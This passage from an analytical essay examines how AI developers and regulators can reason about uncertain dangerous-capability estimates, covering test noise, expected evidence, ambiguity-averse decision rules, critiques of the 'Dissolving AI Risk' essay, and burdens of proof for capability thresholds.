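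Evaluators can also make noise look like danger by choosing which score to report. Suppose a model's true capability is 6 and a team gives it ten separate noisy tests, each with an error of 4. The highest of the ten scores will be about 12 on average, well over the threshold. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes the same effect in ordinary decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated even if every estimate is unbiased. Noisier tests therefore increase the reported danger if a team reports its most worrying score and reduce it if the team reports its most comforting one. A team can still reasonably try ten prompts and keep the best one, because capability means what a competent person can get out of the model. But it should then run that prompt again, since some of its advantage was probably luck.

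In real tests, noise affects results in both directions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half of the time. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the top model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The task lengths are uncertain. When METR has no timings from people who finished a task, a researcher guesses its length, and only about 80 percent of these guesses are within a factor of four of the true value.

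The longest tasks in the collection are probably shorter than labeled, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One rough correction for this would cut the strongest models' time horizons by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60 percent. Correcting for the same noise would raise a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, by perhaps 20 percent. A developer would therefore revise its estimate down for attacks that need only occasional success and up for attacks that need reliability.

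### Before the result is in

A developer that has not run a test yet can already work out how it would respond to each possible score. With the accurate test and the prior above, it should expect a score over 9 about 9 percent of the time. In those cases its probability that the model is above the threshold will average about 24 percent. The other 91 percent of the time the probability will average 0.16 percent. Overall that gives

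0.09 × 24% + 0.91 × 0.16% ≈ 2.3%,

which is where the developer started. Running the test will probably lower its estimate a little, and there is a small chance that it will raise the estimate tenfold. The two balance exactly.

They always do. Write H for "the model is above the threshold" and E for "the score is over 9". Then

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E).

The left side is the estimate before the test, and the right side is the average of the possible estimates after it. Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that merely expecting evidence should not shift anyone's beliefs. A developer that expects testing to raise its estimate on average should already hold the higher estimate. So a missing test is not in itself a reason to raise the estimate above the prior.

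Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The accusers treated a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches were said to pretend to be good. People can reason the same way about AI tests, taking a high score to show that the model is dangerous, a low score to show that it is hiding its ability, and a missing score to show that the developer is afraid to look. Each inference can be reasonable alone. But if a low score is evidence of danger, then either a high score is evidence of safety or the estimate of risk before the test was too low.

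The rule applies only when the reason for the missing test is not itself evidence, and it describes what people should expect of their own beliefs. For other people's beliefs, *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, proves that under certain conditions, two people who start from different beliefs each expect a more informative test to bring the other's average estimate closer to their own.

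Suppose a regulator expects the model's capability to be 9, while the developer still expects 6, and both have a standard deviation of 2. The regulator predicts that the accurate test will raise the developer's best guess to 8.4 on average, and that the noisy test will raise it only to 6.6. The regulator therefore expects poor testing to keep the developer's estimate too low, while the developer can just as consistently expect it to keep the regulator's estimate too high. Outsiders who complain that a developer's ignorance makes its model look safer than it is may well be right, but they are relying on their own prior and should defend it.

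### Hours and log-hours

The argument that a wider spread of capability estimates raises expected harm depends on the scale used to measure capability. METR's time horizon shows how much the choice of scale can matter, since it is measured in hours, which are at least a real unit.

METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so the interval for a 12-hour horizon would run from 6 to 24 hours. That interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, but in hours it extends twice as far above the estimate as below it. METR fits its curves to the logarithm of task length, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons grow exponentially, which makes the trend a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

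Suppose an analyst who was certain of 12 hours now gives even odds to 6 and 24. The average is unchanged in log-hours, because 12 is twice 6 and half of 24, but in hours it has risen to 15. Even odds of 6 and 18 would keep the average at 12 hours but lower the average in log-hours to the equivalent of 10.4 hours. Both changes could be described as greater uncertainty with the same average.

Now suppose harm grows with the square root of the time horizon, so a model has to quadruple its horizon to double the harm.

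| Belief | Average in hours | Average in log-hours, converted back to hours | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours for certain | 12 | 12 | 3.46 |
| 6 or 24 hours | 15 | 12 | 3.67 |
| 6 or 18 hours | 12 | 10.4 | 3.35 |

Uncertainty raises expected harm by 6 percent in one case and lowers it by 3 percent in the other. Only the belief differs between the rows; the model and the world are the same. The square-root curve is concave in hours and convex in log-hours, so an analyst can argue for either side by choosing a scale.

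If harm always rises with capability, an analyst can make the harm curve straight by measuring capability by the harm it does. On that scale, spread around a fixed average has no effect on expected harm. The claim that harm is convex in capability is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how capability is measured. Evidence can then support or refute a specific version of it, such as that doubling the time horizon more than doubles the harm.

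People who think that spread adds harm can reasonably reply that the only open question is which narrower belief to compare the wider one with, and that the source of the uncertainty often answers it. If METR had fewer tasks to work with, its interval for a 12-hour model might widen from a factor of two to a factor of three each way, with the middle staying near 12 hours. That is a spread in log-hours, and convexity in log-hours is easier to satisfy than convexity in hours, as the square-root curve shows. For this kind of error, the first view needs a weaker assumption than it first seemed to. It still needs to assume convexity in log-hours, because a harm curve that levels off for very capable models isn't convex on either scale.

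Changing the scale does not affect the probability of being above a threshold, because a model with a horizon over 10 hours also has a log-horizon over log 10. The median also corresponds to the same horizon on either scale. A developer that reports its median estimate and the probability of crossing the threshold can avoid the argument about units, although neither figure measures how bad a crossing would be.

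### The essay that "dissolved" AI risk

The examples so far involve uncertainty about a single number, but estimates of catastrophe often multiply several uncertain probabilities. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued that accounting for the uncertainty in these probabilities makes AI look much safer. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

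Bates borrowed the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that a galaxy with so many stars ought to contain many civilizations, yet astronomers see no sign of any. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the fraction of planets that develop life, using a single best guess for each.

Sandberg and colleagues used a toy example to show that multiplying single estimates can hide a substantial chance that the galaxy is empty. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises at a given star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If the nine factors instead vary independently over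 their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time. Sandberg and colleagues then drew values at random from published estimates of each real factor and multiplied them. The resulting numbers of civilizations had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and 30 percent were below one.

Bates applied this to a model by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI catastrophe requires six steps to happen in turn. In Bates's survey, 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The average answers ranged from 57 percent, for misaligned AI growing powerful enough to disempower nearly all of humanity, to 97 percent, for strong incentives to build such systems. The six averages multiply to 18.7 percent.

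The simulation picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. A low answer at any step keeps the product low. For example, four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and the sixth answer can't raise that, even if it is 100 percent. Just over half of the products were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. Bates gave 1.6 percent as a single best estimate.

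#### Which average

The 1.6 percent figure is a geometric mean of odds. Bates converted each of the 5,000 probabilities p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied the odds together, approximated the 5,000th root, and converted the result back into a probability. The ordinary average of the same probabilities was about 9.7 percent.

Readers who commented on the essay argued for the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. If each product stands for a world we might live in, the overall chance of catastrophe is the average of the chances in those worlds, weighted by how likely each world is. One reader gave the example of a game played with two coins, which the player wins only if both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2 percent of the time or one that does so 98 percent of the time. The chance of winning is either 1 percent or 49 percent,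 so over many rounds with new coins the player will win about 25 percent of them. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss gains $5 a round on average. A player who used the geometric mean of odds would put the chance of winning at about 9 percent and turn the bet down.

The same point explains why the method worked for the Fermi paradox and fails here. In the toy case, the uncertainty leaves the expected number of civilizations at 100 but changes the chance of finding none. That chance is roughly e^(−N) when the expected number is N. Because this function is steeply curved, averaging it over N gives a very different result from plugging in the average N. The chance of an AI catastrophe is just the average of the simulated probabilities, so spreading them more widely around the same average doesn't change it.

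Finding that average didn't require the simulation, because when the answers are drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. After a reader pointed this out, Bates multiplied the means and got 9.74 percent. The starting figure of 18.7 percent was higher because Bates had combined the answers to each question by the geometric mean of odds before multiplying. Bates admitted to switching methods partway and explained that other people's models had multiplied averages in the same way.

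Treating the answers to different steps as independent was a problem. Suppose one person gives 10 percent for each of the six steps and another gives 99 percent. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and the second at 94 percent, so their average is 47 percent. Mixing their answers step by step adds dozens of imaginary people who give low answers for some steps and high answers for others, and the average falls to 2.6 percent. Bates replied that the answers in the survey were only modestly correlated. When a reader asked for a direct check, Bates multiplied each person's six answers and averaged the products.

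| How the 42 people's answers are combined | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Combine the answers to each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the ordinary average | 17.3% |
| Mix answers between people, then take the ordinary average | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers between people, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

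Bates thought that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, which didn't seem enough to invalidate it when the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude. But the second row is close to the figure that the essay was meant to dispute. Most of the fall to 1.6 percent came from the choice of average, and much of the rest from mixing the answers. The headline figure was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. It rose to around 7 percent when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

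#### Which model

Other readers objected to the six steps because Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning that all six must happen for there to be a catastrophe. Some researchers think the reverse is closer to the truth, with many separate ways to fail and safety only if people avoid them all. If the 42 people had given the same answers about six things that must all go *right* for us to be safe, the same procedure would have put the chance of safety at 1.6 percent and catastrophe at 98.4 percent. Uncertainty about the steps pushes the typical result toward whichever outcome a single step is enough to produce.

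Bates agreed that uncertainty about the model's structure mattered and planned to treat it separately. A search had found only one model with numbers, Carlsmith's, and Bates thought that critics who preferred a different structure should publish their own. A shortened version with four steps still gave a good chance of a low-risk world. That is some evidence that the result didn't depend on the exact number of steps, but the shortened version was still conjunctive.

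#### What the number is for

Bates's main reply was that no single average can replace the full distribution, and that readers were arguing over the less important half of the essay. Bates gave the example of a neighborhood where each house seems to have about a 10 percent risk of fire a year. A builder then explains that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50 percent risk and the others have about 1 percent. No house has a 10 percent risk, and the right response differs greatly between the two kinds of house.

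This is true, and it makes finding out who did the wiring very valuable. But an owner who has to buy insurance before finding out should still use 10 percent, because that is how often houses like this one will burn. The right summary depends on the decision:

- A developer comparing the expected harm of releasing a model with the benefits needs the arithmetic mean of harm over all the possibilities. The median and the geometric mean both leave out most of the effect of the bad cases.
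- A developer whose policy requires safeguards once a model is more than, say, 10 percent likely to have crossed a threshold needs the share of its belief above that threshold.
- A developer deciding whether to pay for another test needs the whole distribution, since the test is useful only if some results would change what it does.

Geometric averages can be appropriate at an earlier step, when someone merges several people's forecasts into one. If three forecasters say 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, the geometric mean of odds gives about 1 percent and the arithmetic mean gives 3.7 percent. One reader who favored the arithmetic mean for decisions accepted the geometric mean for merging forecasts, and another cited two large comparisons of forecasts in which the geometric mean did better than the alternatives. The merged forecast still has a spread, and a developer acting on it should take the arithmetic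 mean over that spread.

Some people doubt that any of these summaries captures everything that matters about a shaky estimate. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, from the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers two estimates that both put a probability at 50 percent, one of them based on much weaker reasoning. It argues that people should give the weaker estimate less weight and be more hesitant to act on it, even if it already includes a proper Bayesian adjustment. Hesitation has no fixed direction either. It would lead a company about to release a model to wait, and a regulator about to block the release to allow it. Anyone who wants shaky probabilities to count in favor of caution needs a further argument about which mistakes are worse.

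## The view that unknown probabilities deserve extra weight

Suppose two developers each estimate a 0.8 percent chance that their model will cause a catastrophe. One bases its estimate on long experience with similar models. The other has never built anything like its model and would have found 0.2 or 1.4 percent about as believable. An expected-value calculation treats the two alike. People who are averse to ambiguity think the second developer should be more cautious, because it doesn't know the odds it is accepting.

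Defenders of ambiguity aversion reject the objection that giving unknown probabilities extra weight counts the same uncertainty twice. They have known about this objection for more than sixty years. Their case starts with bets on colored balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns of 100 balls each. The first has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player who correctly bets on the color of a ball drawn from one of the urns wins $100.

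Most people don't care whether they bet on red or black in either urn. But most would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and the same goes for black. No probabilities fit these choices, because red and black would each need less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn, and their chances must add up to 100 percent.

Ellsberg's other example uses one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

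| Bet | Wins $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

People often prefer I to II and IV to III. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies

P(red) + P(yellow) < P(black) + P(yellow),

so red is less likely than black.

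These choices violate the sure-thing principle, one of the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some case, the size of that payment should not affect which bet a person prefers. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow. Raising that payment to $100 in both turns them into III and IV, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

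Many people kept their choices after thinking about the conflict, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. Others, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, sided with the axioms. Later experiments mostly confirmed Ellsberg's pattern for bets that offer prizes, but some found that people prefer unknown odds when the bet involves losses. An AI catastrophe is a loss, so the common intuition about urns supports caution about AI less strongly than it first seems to.

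Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage making the complaint about double-counting. The cautious person answers that her best guess is good enough for a bet of pennies, but that when the stakes are high she also wants to know how much she might reasonably expect to lose. Her best guess might change with her mood, while the worst reasonable figure may be more stable. Ellsberg turned this into a rule. For each option, calculate

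ρ × (expected value at the best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest reasonable expected value),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the best guess. If winning is worth 6 units and ρ is 1/4, the four bets score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which reproduces the common choices. Bet II, for example, is worth 2 at the best guess and 0 at worst, so it scores ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0 = 0.5. As evidence accumulates, ρ rises toward 1 and the rule approaches ordinary expected value.

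### The worst probability in the range

A simpler and harsher rule uses only the lowest expected value. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which they published as a journal article in 1989, showed exactly which axioms lead to it. A person has a set C of probabilities that she considers possible, and the value of an option f is

V(f) = min over p in C of Eₚ[u(f)],

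where u measures how good each outcome is and Eₚ is the expected value if p is the right probability. She works out each option's expected value under every probability in the set, keeps the lowest, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Hence the name "maxmin".

Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom, which requires that someone who is indifferent between bets f and g stays indifferent when a coin flip replaces each of them half the time with some third bet h. Let f be a bet on red from the unknown urn, and let g and h both be bets on black from it. Mixing g with h is still a bet on black, while mixing f with h means flipping a coin to choose the color, which gives a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Someone who dislikes unknown odds prefers the second mixture, even if she is indifferent between f and g. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require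 independence only when h has the same value in every case and so can't act as a hedge. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Now consider a developer deciding whether to release a model. Release brings a benefit of 1 and a probability p of a catastrophe that costs 100. Not releasing is worth 0. The value of release is then

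1 − 100p,

and the break-even probability is 1 percent. The developer's evidence only narrows p to between 0.1 and 1.5 percent. At the midpoint of 0.8 percent, release is worth +0.2. Under maxmin it is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the developer holds the model back.

Maxmin differs from the rule that Matthew Tokson defends for regulators, which is to choose the option whose worst *outcome* is least bad. The worst outcome of release is a net loss of 99, whether its probability is 1 percent or one in a billion. The developer would therefore never release the model under Tokson's rule, but under maxmin it would release it once evidence brought the highest probability in the range below 1 percent.

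### A milder rule

Maxmin ignores how believable each probability in the range is. It is one of several models that Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey for beliefs that no single probability can express. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the weights. Their formula takes an average twice:

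V(f) = E_μ[ φ( Eₚ[u(f)] ) ].

The inner average is the expected value of f if p is the right probability. The function φ transforms that value, and the outer average weights the results by μ, the decision-maker's belief about which p is right. If φ is a straight line, the possible probabilities can be averaged into one, and the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, a possible low expected value counts for more than an equally likely high one. Klibanoff and colleagues define ambiguity aversion as a dislike of mean-preserving spreads in expected value. Jensen's inequality applies here too, but the curve now describes the decision-maker's taste instead of how harm grows with capability.

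The model relaxes the sure-thing principle only when someone is unsure which probabilities apply. It drops the requirement that they reduce this uncertainty to a single probability before choosing.

Suppose the developer consults two experts it trusts equally. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the other at 1.5 percent, so release is worth either 0.9 or −0.5. Let φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a larger α means a stronger aversion to ambiguity. With α = 1, the developer averages e^(−0.9) = 0.407 and e^(0.5) = 1.649 to get 1.028. A certain value of −ln(1.028), or about −0.03, would give the same result, so release is now slightly worse than holding back.

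In the next table, the range widens while its midpoint stays at 0.8 percent, so only the ambiguity changes. The smooth rule gives equal weight to the two ends of the range.

| Range of p | Expected value at 0.8% | Ellsberg's rule, ρ = 3/4 | Smooth rule, α = 1 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.8% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6% to 1.0% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.4% to 1.2% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.20 |
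| 0.1% to 1.5% | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.50 |

All three ambiguity-averse rules make release look worse as the range widens, but the point at which the developer should stop differs between them. Under the smooth rule, that point depends on α. In the last row, α = 0.5 gives +0.08 and α = 5 gives −0.36. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the maxmin figure of −0.5.

The smooth model's main attraction is that it separates what someone believes (μ) from how much they dislike not knowing (φ). Under maxmin, a wide range of probabilities can reflect thin evidence, a cautious temperament or both, and an outsider can't tell which. Readers have the same problem with a published risk rating that mixes belief with caution.

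The original axioms were impractical because they relied on a person's preferences among bets about which probability is right, and nobody could settle such a bet about a catastrophe that happens at most once. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the model from preferences over ordinary bets. They also studied a special case in which the person believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. This belief is reasonable for an urn but doubtful for the first AI model of its kind.

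### Who sets the range?

The developer's decision under maxmin depends entirely on the figure of 1.5 percent. If it had written 0.9 percent, it would have released the model. The developer can't get the figure from Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, which derives a set of probabilities from a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy the axioms. Someone who doesn't yet know what to choose still needs to find the set some other way.

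One outlying opinion can determine the decision. Suppose a third expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, and the developer gives that expert a weight of 1 percent and splits the rest equally between the other two. The ordinary expected value of release falls from 0.2 to 0.11, while the maxmin value falls from −0.5 to −9. The smooth rule takes the small weight into account, but with α = 1 its value still falls to −4.4 because the exponential magnifies large losses. With α = 0.1, the value remains slightly positive. The smooth rule therefore depends less on the choice of range but more on the choice of α, which no evidence about the AI model can settle.

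### Belief and plausibility

Analysts can make the range less arbitrary by basing it on the evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes that they report two numbers alongside, or even instead of, a probability. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse.

In Lohn's example, an observer has seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim. At least one side has a star, so belief that a star will come up is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. At least two sides have no star, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 represents the observer's ignorance of the three unseen sides.

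For the die, belief and plausibility are the lowest and highest possible chances of a star. The same is true of Ellsberg's second urn, where both are 1/3 for red, but belief is 0 and plausibility is 2/3 for black. A maxmin bettor would use belief when betting on an event and plausibility when betting against it.

Lohn also describes a witness who is reliable 80 percent of the time and accuses a suspect. This gives 80 percent belief in the suspect's guilt but no belief in innocence, since an unreliable accusation is not evidence that the suspect is innocent. The same reasoning can apply to a capability test. Suppose reviewers think that there is an 80 percent chance a test ran properly, and that a proper test would have exposed a dangerous capability. If the model shows no such capability, belief that it is absent is 80 percent, belief that it is present is zero, and the plausibility that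 it is present is 20 percent. A developer that had to prove the capability absent would need to eliminate that 20 percent.

These two measures respond differently when evidence gets weaker. Lohn considers an expert who gives 20 percent to catastrophe and 80 percent to no catastrophe, with no ignorance. An analyst who thinks the expert is only 30 percent reliable multiplies both numbers by 0.3 and assigns the remainder to ignorance. Belief in catastrophe falls from 20 to 6 percent, and plausibility rises from 20 to 76 percent. Lohn calculates probability as

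belief in catastrophe ÷ (belief in catastrophe + belief in no catastrophe),

which is 20 percent both before and after. Greater ignorance therefore lowers one figure, raises another and leaves the third alone.

That formula ignores the unknown part. For the die, it gives 1/3, the share of the sides the observer has seen that have stars. Giving each unseen side an even chance of having a star would give 5/12. For the unreliable expert, splitting the unknown part evenly would give 41 percent rather than 20. Anyone who needs a probability still has to judge how likely the unseen sides are to have stars.

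Disagreement among experts is harder to handle. Lohn considers two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's confidence represents ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32 percent and plausibility is 100 percent. If the rest is instead evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly conflict, and the result depends on how the analyst treats that conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what is left, which makes both belief and plausibility 4.2 percent. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32 percent.

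Lohn warns that belief and plausibility may no longer be lower and upper bounds on probability when sources conflict, and calls the number of possible combination rules an important shortcoming. The method works best when the evidence has known gaps, like the hidden sides of the die. When the evidence is expert opinion, the method mostly moves the arbitrary choice from the range to the rule for combining opinions.

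The brief's practical advice is to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. This advice doesn't depend on any of these rules. Lohn cites a study in which a skeptical group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. In principle, both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it and how much they think they don't know.

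### When holding back is ambiguous too

The analysis so far has assumed that withholding the model has a value of exactly zero, which is unrealistic. A withheld model can't help anyone defend a network, and nobody knows exactly how much harm that does. *Big Bang, Low Bar* treats doing nothing as an option to be judged on the same rough evidence as the others.

Suppose that withholding the model leaves a probability q of an attack that the model would have helped to stop, and that this attack would also cause a loss of 100. If the developer knows that q is 0.4 percent, withholding is worth −0.4. The worst expected value of release is −0.5, so maxmin favors withholding. If the developer only knows that q is between 0 and 0.8 percent, the midpoint is the same, but withholding is now worth −0.8 at worst, so maxmin favors release even though the dangers of release haven't changed. The best guesses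 favor release in both cases, with a value of +0.2 for release and −0.4 for withholding.

Aversion to ambiguity thus favors the option with better-known odds, which may not be the safer one. Ellsberg noticed that this option would often be the status quo, sometimes "even perhaps at high risk", and that people's confidence in familiar options can come from overlooking dangers. In AI, it isn't obvious which option is the familiar one, because for a company that releases a new model every few months, stopping would be the unusual step.

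Someone who thinks ignorance should count against release in particular needs to show that the harms of release are larger or harder to undo than those of delay. That can be a good argument, but it is about how bad the harms are, so the developer can include it by raising the figure of 100 and doesn't need a special rule for ambiguity.

### Turning down free information

In a 2009 critique, *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, then so is some behavior that most economists would call absurd, such as refusing free information.

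A woman who follows maxmin must bet on the color of a ball drawn from Ellsberg's second urn, choosing either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow". She prefers "black or yellow", which has a known 2/3 chance of winning. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins either way. If it isn't, the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so she will choose red. But choosing red whenever the ball isn't yellow amounts to betting on "red or yellow", the bet she liked less at the start. She can foresee this, so she would rather not be told.

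In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that the bettor doesn't dislike information. If she could commit in advance to choosing black, hearing about yellow would do her no harm. More generally, information can't make someone worse off if they can commit to a plan, because they could commit to ignoring it. She turns the offer down because accepting it would leave her unable to stick to her plan.

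Siniscalchi's title refers to three things that a theory of choice can't fully combine: a free choice of attitude toward ambiguity, consistency over time, and judging each decision only by what can still happen. A theory can keep consistency by giving up the third, but then sunk costs affect choices. Someone who paid earlier for a bigger prize on yellow may choose black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, while someone who never paid chooses red. Siniscalchi shares some of the critics' discomfort with this effect of sunk costs but considers the choice among the three a matter of taste.

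The reply convincingly defends the woman's rationality, but it is a less comforting basis for safety policy, because a developer that follows maxmin could have a reason to avoid a test result even if getting it took no money or time. Siniscalchi's argument suggests a remedy, which is for the developer to announce before a test what it will do for each possible result and give someone else the power to hold it to that plan.

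### A higher estimate or a more cautious decision?

Under maxmin, the developer acts as if the probability of catastrophe were 1.5 percent, although its best guess is still 0.8 percent. The same rule can make another company act as if a catastrophe were less likely than its best guess. Suppose a repair company with the same evidence can spend 0.5 now to prepare for a catastrophe, and would then earn 100 if one occurred. If p is the probability of catastrophe, preparing is worth 100p − 0.5, which is lowest when p is lowest. The company therefore acts on a probability of 0.1 percent, an eighth of its best guess. Preparing is then worth −0.4, so it declines, although at 0.8 percent it would expect a profit of 0.3.

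Acting as if p were 1.5 percent is different from believing it. Otherwise, the developer and the repair company would hold opposite beliefs based on the same evidence. Even a single person betting on Ellsberg's second urn would contradict herself. With ρ at 1/4, she acts as if black had a 1 in 12 chance when she bets on it and a 7 in 12 chance when she bets on "red or yellow". Ellsberg called this conservatism rather than pessimism because the bettor gives the worst case extra weight when she chooses but doesn't expect it to happen.

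The view supports a more cautious decision, at least where the alternative has better-known odds, but it doesn't support a higher estimate. Suppose a developer's best guess is 0.8 percent, with a range of 0.1 to 1.5 percent. Publishing 1.5 percent as its estimate would mislead anyone who stands to lose from different outcomes. A regulator who took that figure as a best guess and added a margin for ambiguity would allow for the same ambiguity twice. Publishing both the best guess and the range would let each reader decide how much caution to add.

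## The view that developers must show a dangerous capability is absent

When a developer publishes a best guess and a range that includes the capability threshold, someone still has to decide what to do. Supporters of the rule-out view would treat the model as dangerous until the top of the range is below the threshold, while supporters of the rule-in view would act only once the bottom of the range is above it. Both camps can accept the same evidence and the same estimate but disagree about who should bear the consequences when the evidence is thin.

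### Two burdens of proof

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as firms in other high-risk industries do. Ideally, developers would prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can do this in practice, so most of the evidence would have to come from tests.

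Developers can present those tests in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks such a case into claims, arguments and evidence. In a rule-out, the evidence is a set of test results, and the argument has to show why a model that fails those tests would also fail at the dangerous task itself.

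Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) makes the case for acting on demonstrated capabilities. In Righetti's example, a chief executive learns that the company's model answers hard biology questions as well as PhD students do. Locking the model down or pausing development would be very costly for the company and would deprive others of the model's benefits. But neither a knowledge test nor a test of finding the mistake in a failed lab procedure shows that the model can teach a layperson to make a weapon. Righetti quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

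Righetti still worries that a dangerous model will pass every existing test and decision-makers will find the evidence too weak to act on. He proposes a test hard enough to convince them, in which novices would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half would have only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a basic lab and perhaps three months.

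A model that fails easy tests is probably safe, but one that passes them may or may not be dangerous. The two views therefore lead to the same conclusion about a model that fails the easy tests or one that gets novices through the virus trial. They differ when a model has passed the easy tests and nobody has run the hard one. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests preparing for this case by designing "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in principle. Developers could then choose cheaper tests so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the hard one too.

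### The same ten attempts under each rule

The 3 to 56 percent interval given earlier for two successes in ten attempts is an exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Its lower limit is the success rate at which a model would succeed two or more times in ten only 2.5 percent of the time. Its upper limit is the rate at which a model would succeed two or fewer times only 2.5 percent of the time. With no successes in ten, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit p solves

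(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025,

which gives 31 percent. (The 26 percent mentioned earlier for ten failures is lower because it puts the whole 5 percent chance of error at one end.)

Suppose that safeguards are required when a model's success rate exceeds 5 percent. A rule based on the lower confidence limit wouldn't require them after two successes in ten attempts, even though the observed rate is four times the threshold. A rule based on the upper limit would require them even if the model failed all ten attempts.

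*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum trigger for cyber safeguards that all AI companies could share. Models are tested on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Under this proposal, a model would need stronger safeguards when the lower limit of the exact confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero.

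| Model | Complete attacks | Exact 95% interval | Lower limit above 5%? | Upper limit above 5%? | Lower limit above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% | no | yes | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% | no | yes | no |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% | no | yes | yes |
| Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% | yes | yes | yes |

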